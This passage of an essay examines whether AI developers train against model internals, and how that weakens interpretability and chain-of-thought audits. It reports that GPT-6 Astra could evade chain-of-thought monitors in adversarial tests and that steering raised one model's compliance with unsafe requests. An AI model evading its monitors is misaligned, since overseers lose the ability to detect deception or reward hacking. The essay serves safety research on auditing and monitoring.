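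Most of these methods could not meet the first rule, because ablation, steering and gradient routing all act while a model learns a task. Evaluating only the earlier version would also miss problems that the intervention causes. For example, steering with the sycophancy vector made Qwen2.5-14B comply with more unsafe requests. The rules make more sense for a final stage of training meant only to remove bad behaviour, and even then a developer should audit both versions.

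### What frontier developers say they do

Anthropic reports that it investigated Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour before release using activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output. It also used natural-language autoencoders in that audit. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a limited set of partners, Anthropic also examined the model's internals during training. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the model's safety report, an automated system sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those with unusually active features for deception, reward hacking and similar concepts. Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

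This is monitoring and adds no score to the loss or the reward. But if staff fix the training tasks based on what they see in the features, they add the kind of slight pressure that Mowshowitz warned about.

In an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI says it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning in the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so that monitors can keep using the chain of thought. The policy doesn't mention activations.

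In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that some training of released models had accidentally graded the chain of thought. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence of damage to monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood was more critical of Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which argued that developers can easily apply training pressure to properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then mislead them badly. Activations are less exposed to this mistake because a grader that reads transcripts never receives them, but a developer who deliberately uses activations in training loses that protection.

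OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Its August 2026 monitoring plan uses such classifiers to watch for safety violations by the models themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, says OpenAI uses no white-box techniques beyond chain-of-thought monitoring but is investing in other methods. These accounts are compatible if the commentary means techniques for auditing a model's motives rather than for detecting abuse.

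The need for such techniques is growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told it to. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions, but OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was becoming really hard and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. If the chain of thought becomes less useful as the protected test, training on internals has a greater downside.

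The evidence on training at Google DeepMind is the expectation of one researcher, Nanda, who wrote early in 2026 that he would be very surprised to see internals used in frontier training in the near future. Axios reports that the company released a large open set of interpretability tools in December 2025, partly to find differences between what a model writes and its internal state. Neither his expectation nor the release establishes a company policy on training.

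Anthropic and OpenAI describe inspection and monitoring, which leaves open whether either has also used ablation, steering or a probe reward on a released model. Outsiders would need that information to interpret an audit based on the model's internals. A low deception reading means much less if the same features, or closely related ones, helped to shape the model. A developer could provide this information by publishing which tools it used in training, which it held out, and how often it consulted the held-out tools before choosing the model it released.
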